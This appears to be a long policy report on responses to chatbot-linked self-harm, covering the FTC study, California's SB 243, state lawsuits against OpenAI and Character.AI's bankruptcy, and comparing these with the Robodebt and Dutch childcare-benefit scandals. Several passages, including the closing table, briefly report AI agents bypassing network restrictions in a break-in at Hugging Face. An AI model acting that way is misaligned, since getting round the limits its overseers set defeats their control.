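| 27 October 2025 | OpenAI publishes estimates of how many users show signs of distress |
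| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces that under-18s will lose open-ended chats |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect; Character.AI agrees to settle five cases, including Garcia's |
| June 2026 | Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI |
| August 2026 | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens |
| 12 October 2026 | Character Technologies files for bankruptcy |
| 14 October 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI |
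| 23 October 2026 | Texas sues OpenAI |
| 2 December 2026 | Character.AI announces the winning bids for its business |

### What the FTC study has produced

The FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. It also asked how the companies make money from users' engagement, how they approve characters and what they tell parents. The FTC used section 6(b), which lets it demand information for a study that has no specific law enforcement purpose. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for such a study, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025).

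Almost 15 months later, the FTC appears to have published no findings. It has taken longer before. It ordered social media and video companies to answer similar questions in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. At that pace, it would report on chatbots in the middle of 2029.

The FTC's questions may have influenced companies before the agency issued any report. Companies had 45 days to answer, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*, so the first deadlines would have fallen around 25 October 2025. OpenAI published its estimates of users in distress on 27 October, and Character.AI announced its restriction on minors two days later. The FTC had asked both companies how they measured harm and limited children's use. The timing may be a coincidence, since companies often negotiate extensions, but Character.AI cited questions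 from regulators among its reasons for the restriction.

The complaint that study delays action is stronger for enforcement, because the FTC can also take companies to court. In the summer of 2026, it opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies under the main federal consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Such investigations can lead to civil penalties, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Investigation Into OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies* (2026). If the agency had started with an investigation in September 2025, it might have been most of a year ahead. But nobody has shown that the FTC would have done so. When it announced the study, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called both protecting children and "fostering innovation" top priorities, which does not suggest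 that the agency was about to sue.

### What made the companies change their products

The table compares five changes with the pressure that preceded them and the reason the company gave.

| Change | Pressure that came first | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI shows users who mention self-harm a pop-up with crisis resources, 2024 | Setzer's death and Garcia's lawsuit | Continuing investment in safety |
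| OpenAI plans safeguards for teenagers and people in crisis, September 2025 | The Raine lawsuit, a week earlier | Recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises |
| OpenAI retrains its default model, October 2025 | The Raine lawsuit and the FTC's orders | To recognise distress more reliably and guide people towards help |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s, announced October 2025 | Several lawsuits, the FTC's orders and SB 243 | News reports and questions from regulators |
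| OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Many lawsuits, including Florida's | A general focus on product safety |

A death or a lawsuit preceded each of these changes. OpenAI responded fastest. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes its plan to start sending conversations that showed acute distress to models that reason before they answer, and to launch as many other improvements as possible within 120 days. OpenAI announced the plan nine days before the FTC announced its study, so the study cannot have caused it. Some of the work probably began before the Raines sued, and the lawsuit may have affected the timing more than the content.

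Character.AI's restriction was the most drastic change, and no single pressure explains it. By October 2025 the company faced lawsuits from several families, questions from the FTC, an inquiry by Democratic senators and a new California law. Still, the company's mention of regulators is the best evidence in this case that study can speed up action. A company that must tell a federal agency what it knows about teenagers' conversations can expect the agency to ask later what it did about them.

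The lawsuits have led to more product changes than accountability. Garcia's case ended in a settlement 15 months after it began, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death. The Raine case shows how hard that question is to answer. Replying to the suit in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it. Even if both claims are true, the chatbot could have made matters worse, because a bad answer may more easily harm someone already at risk.

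### What California required

SB 243 applies to companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that hold human-like conversations and can meet a user's social needs. A company must have and publish a procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis line. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also say that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images.

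The law also lets an injured user sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, points out that users can go to court without waiting for a regulator. They must still show that a violation injured them, so a parent could not collect merely because a company failed to publish its procedure.

California passed its law without waiting for research on whether chatbots cause suicide, but the law requires companies to collect some evidence. From July 2027, they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and they must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thinking. The law combines this reporting, which is the kind of evidence-seeking policy that Casper and colleagues recommended, with a safeguard that already applies.

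Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. It would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or other dangerous behaviour. Newsom said the restrictions were so broad that they might amount to a total ban for minors. He therefore accepted the evidence as good enough for break reminders and crisis referrals, but not for something close to a ban.

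### The states' lawsuits

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed in their own courts, but they share lawyers and their complaints share long passages of text. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not. The examples of harm include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. The states also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

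As in California's suit against OpenAI, the charge of misleading the public requires little scientific evidence. The states do not have to prove that a particular teenager would be alive if ChatGPT had answered differently. A similar approach had worked against Meta, which agreed in August to a $942 million settlement, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

The suits address both present harms and future risks. They also cite the break-in at Hugging Face, and Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's tests of autonomous agents. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states want to restrict the development of AI models that improve themselves unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. Attention to rogue AI does not seem to have crowded out concern for suicidal teenagers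 here, since the attorneys general put both in the same complaint.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It has a point about being singled out, since the FTC had questions for seven companies. Politics may also have played some part, as seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. When the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, sued OpenAI nine days later, Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, noted that Elon Musk, an OpenAI competitor, was funding Paxton's campaign for the US Senate. None of this makes the allegations false, and courts have yet to rule on them.

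The states took longer to sue than the families did. Florida sued ten months after the Raines, and the eight states sued four months after Florida. The states did not say they were waiting for the FTC, and they sued without its report.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies blamed its bankruptcy on high costs together with "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", in a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). But the company also said in its filings that the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems, according to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026). Running the chatbots cost a great deal and brought in little revenue. The case is therefore poor evidence either that liability can drive a dangerous product off the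 market or that families' lawsuits destroyed a healthy company.

The Character.ai platform will probably outlast the company that made it. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, and Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the intellectual property and for certain legal claims. A court hearing on the sales is due on 7 and 8 December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that the buyer will keep the service running but will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18.

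The states may have influenced that last condition. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a large group of attorneys general told the court that any sale would have to address child safety, age checks and privacy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they did not object to a sale but reserved the right to do so. That was probably enough to make a buyer cautious about taking on children's accounts. But the condition can protect only users the company has identified as children, so a 15-year-old who registered as an adult would be transferred to the new owner with everyone else.

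The bankruptcy is worse for anyone whose claim is still unresolved. The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, according to the court notice *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). This generally means that injured users must seek payment from the sale proceeds, alongside other creditors, and cannot pursue the new owner for earlier harm. The two bids total a little over $52 million. The company has more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*, and the bankruptcy itself will use up some of the money. Insurance might pay some claims, but a family that took two years to decide to sue may find little left, even if the law is on its side.

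### What OpenAI's 0.15 percent means

OpenAI's estimates of October 2025 are the most quoted figures on this subject. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that about 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the figure as follows:

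800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

The problem is therefore large enough to justify serious work on how ChatGPT answers. If a company handled just one in a hundred of these conversations badly, it would be failing 12,000 people a week.

The number is imprecise. OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change it a lot, and that the company has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. If its system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, such as a novelist writing a sad chapter, that would add 400,000 people, a third of the total. The system also misses people who hint at their plans or never mention them.

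Even an exact count would not show that ChatGPT had caused anyone's distress. In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4 percent of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. A weekly figure and a yearly figure are not directly comparable, but with so many people in distress, any product with 800 million users will have a great many of them among its customers. The same 1.2 million is consistent with at least three situations:

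- Most of these people were already suicidal, and the chatbot made no difference.
- Many came for help with homework or for company, and the conversations made them worse.
- Many came in distress, and the chatbot persuaded some of them to call a friend or a doctor.

To tell these apart, researchers would need to know how the same people, or very similar ones, would have fared without the chatbot. OpenAI has published no such data.

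OpenAI did publish estimates of how much its answers had improved. Clinicians who compared replies to 630 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide found 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. On an automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations, the share of acceptable answers rose to 91 percent, from 77 percent for the previous version of GPT-5. OpenAI chose the cases and the standard, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. More importantly, these figures measure the chatbot's answers, not what happened to the people who read them. They are good evidence that a company can improve its answers quickly, since OpenAI made most of these improvements within about two months of the Raine lawsuit.

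### Whether chatbots make people worse or better

The best evidence of benefit comes from a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College built to provide therapy. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. They gave 106 the chatbot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. On a 27-point scale, depression scores fell by an average of 6.1 points with the chatbot and 2.6 on the waiting list. Because participants were assigned at random, this substantial difference is evidence that the chatbot reduced depression symptoms.

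The Therabot trial is not evidence about Character.AI, because researchers designed Therabot for treatment, staff watched the conversations and stepped in when something went wrong, and the participants were adults. The trial also compared Therabot with a waiting list. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which tends to make any treatment look better than it would against a real alternative.

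In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may simply have talked more. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one was better or worse than not using one.

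Medical records provide more direct signs of harm. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, most often by strengthening delusions. The true number could be much higher, because doctors rarely ask about chatbots. It could also be somewhat lower, since worsening illness may have led some patients to use chatbots. The study supports the claim that chatbots can make some vulnerable people worse, but it does not measure how often this happens.

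None of these studies could have detected an effect on suicide. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so researchers running a trial with 1,000 ordinary participants would expect about one suicide every seven years. Researchers will need to link millions of users' records to what happened to those users, and only the companies have the records. The FTC can demand some of them, which is the best argument for its study, provided that it eventually publishes results.

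### Safeguards and bans

Governments and companies can adopt low-burden safeguards without first establishing whether chatbots cause self-harm. Showing a crisis line to a user who is only writing a novel takes a few seconds of that user's time, but someone who is planning suicide may die if the chatbot doesn't show one. Crisis referrals are useful even if chatbots have never caused a suicide, because some users are in danger for other reasons. The same reasoning applies to break reminders and to training models not to help with self-harm.

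Some safeguards have drawbacks that are easy to miss. An alert to parents could save a child, but it could also endanger a child who confides in a chatbot because of violence at home. Strict age checks require adults as well as children to hand over identity documents or face scans. These measures need more evidence to justify them than a pop-up does, but much less than a ban does.

A broad ban could take away help as well as danger. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to a November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* from GAO, Congress's audit agency. That is probably around 8 million people. In an earlier survey by McBain and colleagues (2025), 93 percent of young people who had sought such advice found it helpful. This is some evidence of a benefit, but not proof, because people tend to like answers that agree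 with them, including bad ones.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues for targeted safeguards and parental controls over blanket bans that would cut children off from useful tools. The paper was written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank funded partly by technology companies, but the objection to bans is serious. It applies most clearly to Texas, which is seeking to bar minors from ChatGPT altogether, according to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026). Even a teenager who uses ChatGPT only for algebra would lose access. Character.AI's restriction was narrower, since under-18s could still use the app to create stories and videos.

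Supporters of a ban can reply that children should not be test subjects while researchers measure the harm. No one would sell a new antidepressant to 13-year-olds just because its harm was unproven, and companies could be required to show that companion chatbots are safe for children before offering them. This is a strong argument for banning products designed to keep a lonely child talking. It is weaker for general chatbots, because millions of young people already use them and nobody knows whether a ban would help or harm those users.

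Suppose that out of 10,000 teenagers who confide in a chatbot, 30 get worse because of it and 300 get better. A ban would protect the 30 but deprive the 300 of help, and whether it was justified would depend on how badly the 30 were hurt. If instead 300 got worse and 30 got better, the case for a ban would be very strong. Researchers don't yet know which case is closer to the truth.

Character.AI created a natural experiment when it removed open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. Users aged 17 lost access while 18-year-olds, who are otherwise very similar, kept it. Researchers could compare the two groups' hospital visits for self-harm before and after the change, or ask both groups how they were before and after it. They would need the company's records to identify who had been using the app heavily. The business is about to change hands and the sale excludes under-18s' data, so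 the court and the attorneys general would have to act soon to ensure that somebody keeps those records in a form that protects the children's privacy.

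## Wrongful welfare debts in Australia and the Netherlands

Automated welfare systems clearly caused harm in two older scandals, while chatbot companies can still dispute whether their products caused a death. In Australia, the government used a faulty calculation to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people who had received benefits. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and reclaimed childcare benefits that many had already spent on childcare.

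Both systems are no longer in use, and both were much simpler than today's AI. Australia's Robodebt mostly did arithmetic. Both cases are still useful here because inquiries have traced nearly the whole course of events, from the first warnings to compensation. Each government ran its own system and could have switched it off at any time, so a lack of legal power cannot explain the delay in stopping it.

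### How Robodebt created false debts

The Australian scheme began in 2015 as a budget measure to recover supposed overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that could compel evidence. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and their payments fell as they earned more. The welfare department compared these reports with tax office records of yearly income. If they did not match and the person did not supply payslips, the computer spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights, a method called *income averaging*.

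Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight in a warehouse from July to December, or A$26,000 in all. She has no work from January to June and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits. She reports everything correctly. Under a simplified rule, her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. The computer would calculate:

- Average income: A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight
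- Apparent overpayment: (A$1,000 − A$100) × 0.5 = A$450 a fortnight
- Apparent debt: A$450 × 13 fortnights on benefits = A$5,850

The student owes nothing. The computer moved half of her earnings, A$13,000, into months when she earned no money, then charged her for not reporting them.

Averaging gives the right answer only for people whose earnings hardly change during the year, and many people on benefits have irregular work. Peter Whiteford, who examined the method for the royal commission, pointed out in The Conversation that it worked particularly badly for students, because the academic year doesn't match the Australian tax year, which runs from July to June. People could correct the error with payslips, but someone who got a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from 2010, perhaps from an employer that had since closed.

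Counts of the victims differ because they measure different things. Mortgage Business reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that it collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The highest count, more than 500,000 victims, comes from *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by Australian Government ministers whose political opponents had run the scheme. Some people went without food, and the royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

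### Who knew that averaging was unlawful

In December 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the legislation. The proposal that ministers approved in 2015 did not mention the problem.

Victims found out when the letters arrived. The government automated the process in 2016, and by January 2017 people were collecting stories of false debts on a public website. From March 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, began to rule that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to "numerous" such decisions at the tribunal's first level. The department did not appeal, although an appeal could have led to a published decision on whether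 the whole scheme was lawful. It accepted the rulings in individual cases and kept sending letters to other people.

The royal commission found that officials had also misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government agencies, during a 2017 investigation of the scheme. The Ombudsman's report recommended improvements but did not resolve whether averaging was legal, and the government then cited the report to defend the scheme. In 2018 an outside law firm advised that averaging was unlawful, but the department left the advice as a draft and did not act on it.

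The government conceded a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019, almost five years after its own lawyers' warning.

### How the Dutch system punished parents

The Dutch scandal resulted more from several harsh practices than from a single mistake. Parents in the Netherlands can claim a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare, and the tax authority pays it in advance. Together, the practices turned a small irregularity, or none at all, into a ruinous debt.

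From 2013 the tax authority used a computer model to score applications for the risk of errors or fraud, and staff examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. The model took into account whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority later judged unlawful and discriminatory. Staff could not see why the model had selected an application, so they had reason to suspect a problem but did not know which problem to look for.

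When officials suspected a childcare agency of fraud, they also investigated everyone who used it. In 2014 they stopped payments to more than 200 families who used one agency in Eindhoven. Nobody seems to have established how many of the scandal's victims were harmed because of the model and how many because of these group investigations.

Once officials had picked a family, they often left it little chance. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the minister responsible for compensation, lists five signs that officials had treated a parent with bias:

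- They stopped the benefit without looking at the individual case.
- They demanded far too many documents.
- They ran a "zero tolerance" investigation.
- They did not ask again when a document was missing.
- They refused or cut the benefit over the slightest irregularity.

The tax authority also read the law as all or nothing. A parent who received €10,000 in a year but could not prove she had paid the last €200 of her own share had to repay the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. If officials decided the parent had acted with "intent or gross negligence", they also refused her an affordable payment plan. A family could therefore be given a high risk score and later lose its home without anyone showing that it had cheated.

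The practices hit minorities especially hard. By the end of 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had ruled on 31 individual complaints and found racial discrimination in 28, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report on compensation, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). In 27 of the 28, the discrimination was indirect, meaning that an apparently neutral practice had put a group at a disadvantage. The count covers only people who complained, so it does not show how common discrimination was among all the victims.

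As in Australia, the tax authority had a clear internal warning. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, then one of its legal advisers and now the state secretary in charge of compensation, wrote that the authority had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice. That August, the National Ombudsman called the treatment of 232 families disproportionately harsh and also recommended compensation. The government accepted only in November 2019 that officials had been biased, after an advisory committee it had appointed said so.

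### Where the delay arose

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2015 | 2005, when the benefit began; a tougher hunt for fraud from 2013 |
| Internal legal warning | December 2014 | March 2017 |
| Outside warning | Tribunal decisions from March 2017 | National Ombudsman, August 2017 |
| Official admission | November 2019 | November 2019 |
| Main inquiry | Royal commission, 2022–2023 | Parliamentary committee, 2020 |
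| People affected | More than 400,000 given unlawful debts | 43,753 parents recognised by the end of 2025 |
| Outstanding in 2026 | A$475 million for about 125,000 people | Most of an expected 26,000 claims for additional damage |

Both governments ignored a serious harm for years. No scientific body delayed them, partly because no AI assessment body existed at the time, so these cases cannot rule out that such a body would cause delay. Officials did not ask for more research either. They had legal advice, complaints and rulings, which they disregarded or kept from others.

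The evidence officials needed was also simple. One student with a payslip could prove that averaging had produced a false debt, and since the computer treated everyone the same way, her case was good evidence about everyone else with irregular earnings. Officials did not need to estimate how many such people there were before suspending the letters. A channel for affected people's evidence, such as the one Venturini and Meira propose for the United Nations, would have added little here, because the evidence had already reached the officials in charge.

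The idea that victims and lawyers knew the debts were wrong while officials ignored the problem fits Australia better than the Netherlands. Dutch parents knew they had not cheated, but their lawyers kept losing because the highest court accepted the tax authority's reading of the law. The parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal in 2020 blamed judges and parliament as well as ministers and officials. It concluded that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned a month later.

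The Australian Ombudsman's investigation did contribute to the delay, because it gave the government something reassuring to quote. This was mostly the fault of the officials who misled the Ombudsman, but scientific assessment bodies can be misled in a similar way when they depend on information from the companies they assess. A review based on incomplete information can do more harm than no review if it persuades people that the problem has been properly examined.

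### What the inquiries added

Governments could have stopped both systems without an inquiry, but they probably needed one to establish who was responsible. According to the royal commissioner's preface, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Australian government gave the inquiry more than 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses testified over 303 hours of hearings. Commissioner Catherine Holmes had expected to find out how such a "patently unreliable" method became government policy, but she was startled by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public. A victim with a payslip could show that her debt was wrong, but she had no way to discover the 2014 legal advice or how officials had dealt with the Ombudsman.

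These discoveries led to more compensation for the victims. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that an earlier settlement included A$112 million in compensation and did not account for what the royal commission later uncovered. Lawyers went back to court, and in June 2026 a judge approved a further A$475 million, more than four times the earlier amount. The slow, thorough investigation therefore helped people who wanted accountability, even though they had not needed it to know that the scheme should end.

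Dutch inquiries revealed that a model had scored parents' benefit applications and that nationality had affected the scores. Parents could see that the tax authority had stopped their benefits, but even careful ones could not have known about the scoring, and those who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. Such hidden discrimination is a good reason for investigations by people who have access to the system. It is also the kind of harm for which the claim that "the evidence already exists" is least true.

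Holmes's royal commission advised against a general compensation scheme because it would be too complex, and recommended higher welfare payments instead, according to SBS. Higher payments would have helped people still on benefits, but not a former student who now had a job. Separately, in October 2026 the government invited more than 50,000 people to seek compensation for unlawful suspensions of their welfare payments, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026). It is unclear whether automation played any part in the suspensions.

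### Compensation that is still unpaid

About 125,000 Australians will share the A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. They were still waiting for it in September 2026, though AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that payment was due before the end of the year. Parliament passed a law that month to stop the money from reducing people's other benefits (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported another dispute, brought by the company that had financed the lawsuit. Victims have waited longer for this compensation than the scheme lasted. Robodebt has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what it wrongly collected.

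The Dutch government tried to pay quickly. In December 2020 it promised every recognised victim at least €30,000, even those who had lost less. By the end of 2025 it had paid this minimum to 43,301 parents, and the average award was about €40,400. It had also paid 115,368 of their children up to €10,000 each. The operation had cost about €6.9 billion, of which only a little over €1.7 billion was basic compensation for parents, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of ministerial answers to the Dutch parliament. The rest went on debt relief, support for families, staff to run the operation and other expenses.

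To pay quickly, officials had to check quickly who was a victim, and they made many mistakes. They missed 14,805 parents, about a third of all recognised victims, whom they accepted only after a fuller review. They may also have accepted many people who were not victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation, and that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about it. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) summarises NRC's finding that this slowed help for real victims.

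Palmen called the report incorrect and incomplete. She argued that nobody could tell how many parents had been wrongly compensated without redoing every assessment, which she refused to do because it would alarm parents and cause more delay. Both reasons are fair, but her refusal means that NRC's figure, equal to almost half of all recognised victims, will probably remain neither proved nor disproved. The dispute is partly about old records, because some parents qualified when the tax authority could not show that it had written to them before stopping their benefit. Auditors have since found that its database of sent and received letters was reliable. Officials might have made fewer mistakes, without taking much longer, if they had used it from the start.

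The most difficult claims are for additional damage, such as a lost house, a failed business or poor health. Parents had submitted more than 20,000 of these by June 2026. The original committee for such claims would have needed another 10 to 20 years to clear its queue, so the government now directs parents to either a foundation that hears each parent's story or a faster online service with standard amounts. Four in five parents choose the foundation. It completes about 300 claims a month but would have to complete at least 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 deadline, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). In July it had about 7,250 open claims, which would take two years at the current rate.

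Courts have not managed to speed up compensation. By the end of 2025, judges had ordered the compensation agency 17,937 times to decide a case by a certain date, and it had missed 14,083 of those deadlines. In June 2026 the highest administrative court concluded that fines for lateness no longer worked. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported in October that the government now expects to miss the 2027 deadline and that a year's delay would cost about €200 million.

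Money also cannot undo all of the harm, because some of the families had children taken into care. The government had promised to review all those cases, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the government would not do so for now. Only stopping the system while the children were still at home could have prevented the harm to these families.

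### Simple systems and serious harm

Robodebt did enormous damage with a calculation simple enough to do by hand. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that this was not an anomaly. It concludes that the risk of harm from AI has so far correlated "only weakly" with how capable a model is, and that the way people design, test and use a system matters more.

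Hoffmann identified six ways in which AI leads to harm by studying more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. In a random sample of 200 cases used to check the categories, 89 involved an AI failure, meaning an error, malfunction or bias. The other categories are systems built to do harm, misuse, attacks on AI systems, failures of human oversight, and harm from using a working system in the wrong setting. Robodebt fits best in the last category because the computer did exactly what officials had set it up to do, although the result was hardly accidental on the part of officials who had read the legal advice.

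Several of Hoffmann's cases closely resemble the welfare scandals. One algorithm miscalculated the hours of care for more than 19 percent of the people on a benefits programme. They complained, but neither the agency nor the software company found the error until a lawsuit made them look. In Britain, a testing company used voice recognition to catch people who had sent someone else to take their English test. The software flagged 97 percent of the recordings, a rate so high that anyone should have suspected the software was faulty. Human reviewers still declared more than half of the tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas as a result.

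Hoffmann did not calculate a correlation for the CSET finding, which is based on how many of the cases involved simple systems built for one purpose. Such systems have been used longer and more widely, so they would produce more reported incidents even if each one were safer than an advanced model. The database also depends on journalists, who prefer dramatic stories, and it cannot include disasters that have not happened yet. The study came out in October 2025, before the break-in at Hugging Face, which agents with little hacking skill could not have carried out. The finding is good evidence about harm up to that October, but a poor guide to what more capable systems might do.

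These cases still matter for assessment bodies that concentrate on the most advanced models. Neither the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which left out bias, nor rules based on training compute would have caught Robodebt or the Dutch risk model. To catch such systems, an assessment body would have to start from their uses, such as deciding who gets benefits or visas, and ask how often the decisions are wrong and whether people can get them corrected.

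The EU's AI Act does this in part, by placing extra duties on AI systems that help decide who can receive public benefits. However, its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the Act would probably cover a self-learning risk model like the Dutch one but not Robodebt.

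## Where time was lost in each case, and when waiting for evidence pays

Australian officials kept Robodebt running for almost five years after government lawyers had warned against it, though they were not waiting for a study. California waited for one and passed a weaker law a year after the veto. The table compares these two cases with four others. Its fourth column covers only official inquiries into the particular problem, not general reviews such as the International AI Safety Report.

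| Harm or law | First clear warning | First first-response measure | First formal assessment | First binding rule or judgment | First redress | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | December 2014: government lawyers | None known before November 2019 | 2017: Ombudsman | March 2017: tribunal rulings in single cases | A$112 million settlement, before the 2022–2023 royal commission | Stopping the scheme: almost five years |
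| Dutch childcare benefits | March 2017: the tax authority's legal adviser | None known before November 2019 | August 2017: National Ombudsman | October 2019: highest administrative court | December 2020: promise of at least €30,000 each | Paying victims: unfinished after six years |
| Sexual images made by Grok | May 2025: early reports | 8 January 2026: X limits image generation | 11 June 2026: Canada's privacy commissioner | 26 March 2026: Amsterdam court | None known | Rulings by Ofcom and the European Commission: still awaited |
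| Chatbots and self-harm in the US | October 2024: Garcia's lawsuit | 2024: Character.AI's crisis pop-up | FTC study, ordered in September 2025 and still unpublished | 13 October 2025: SB 243 | January 2026: Character.AI agrees to settle | The federal study: almost 15 months so far |
| Catastrophic AI risk in California | May 2023: extinction statement | 2025: developers' voluntary safeguards | March 2025: working group's draft | 29 September 2025: SB 53 | Does not apply | Passing a law: 28 months |
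| Break-in at Hugging Face | May 2026: agents bypass network restrictions | By 26 August 2026: OpenAI tightens its tests | 21 September 2026: UN panel's brief | None; California sued on 16 November | None known | A judgment: still to come |

### What study did in each case

The study was the slowest step only in the chatbot case, and there the families, the companies and the state legislature acted without it. In the other five cases, most of the time was spent getting powerful people to stop something, pass a law, reach a ruling or pay.

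Study clearly delayed a rule in only one case, when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked for better evidence, though he also had other objections. Robodebt is a partial second example, because the government used the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme. The Dutch case is less clear. An advisory committee reported more than two years after the National Ombudsman did, and it may have either broken the deadlock or given ministers a reason to delay the admission. The dates are consistent with both.

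Study made action possible mostly in the later stages. Newsom's experts supplied much of SB 53, the royal commission led to a much larger settlement for Robodebt's victims, and California's lawyers cited OpenAI's own research in their complaint. The FTC's questions may also have helped push Character.AI into restricting minors.

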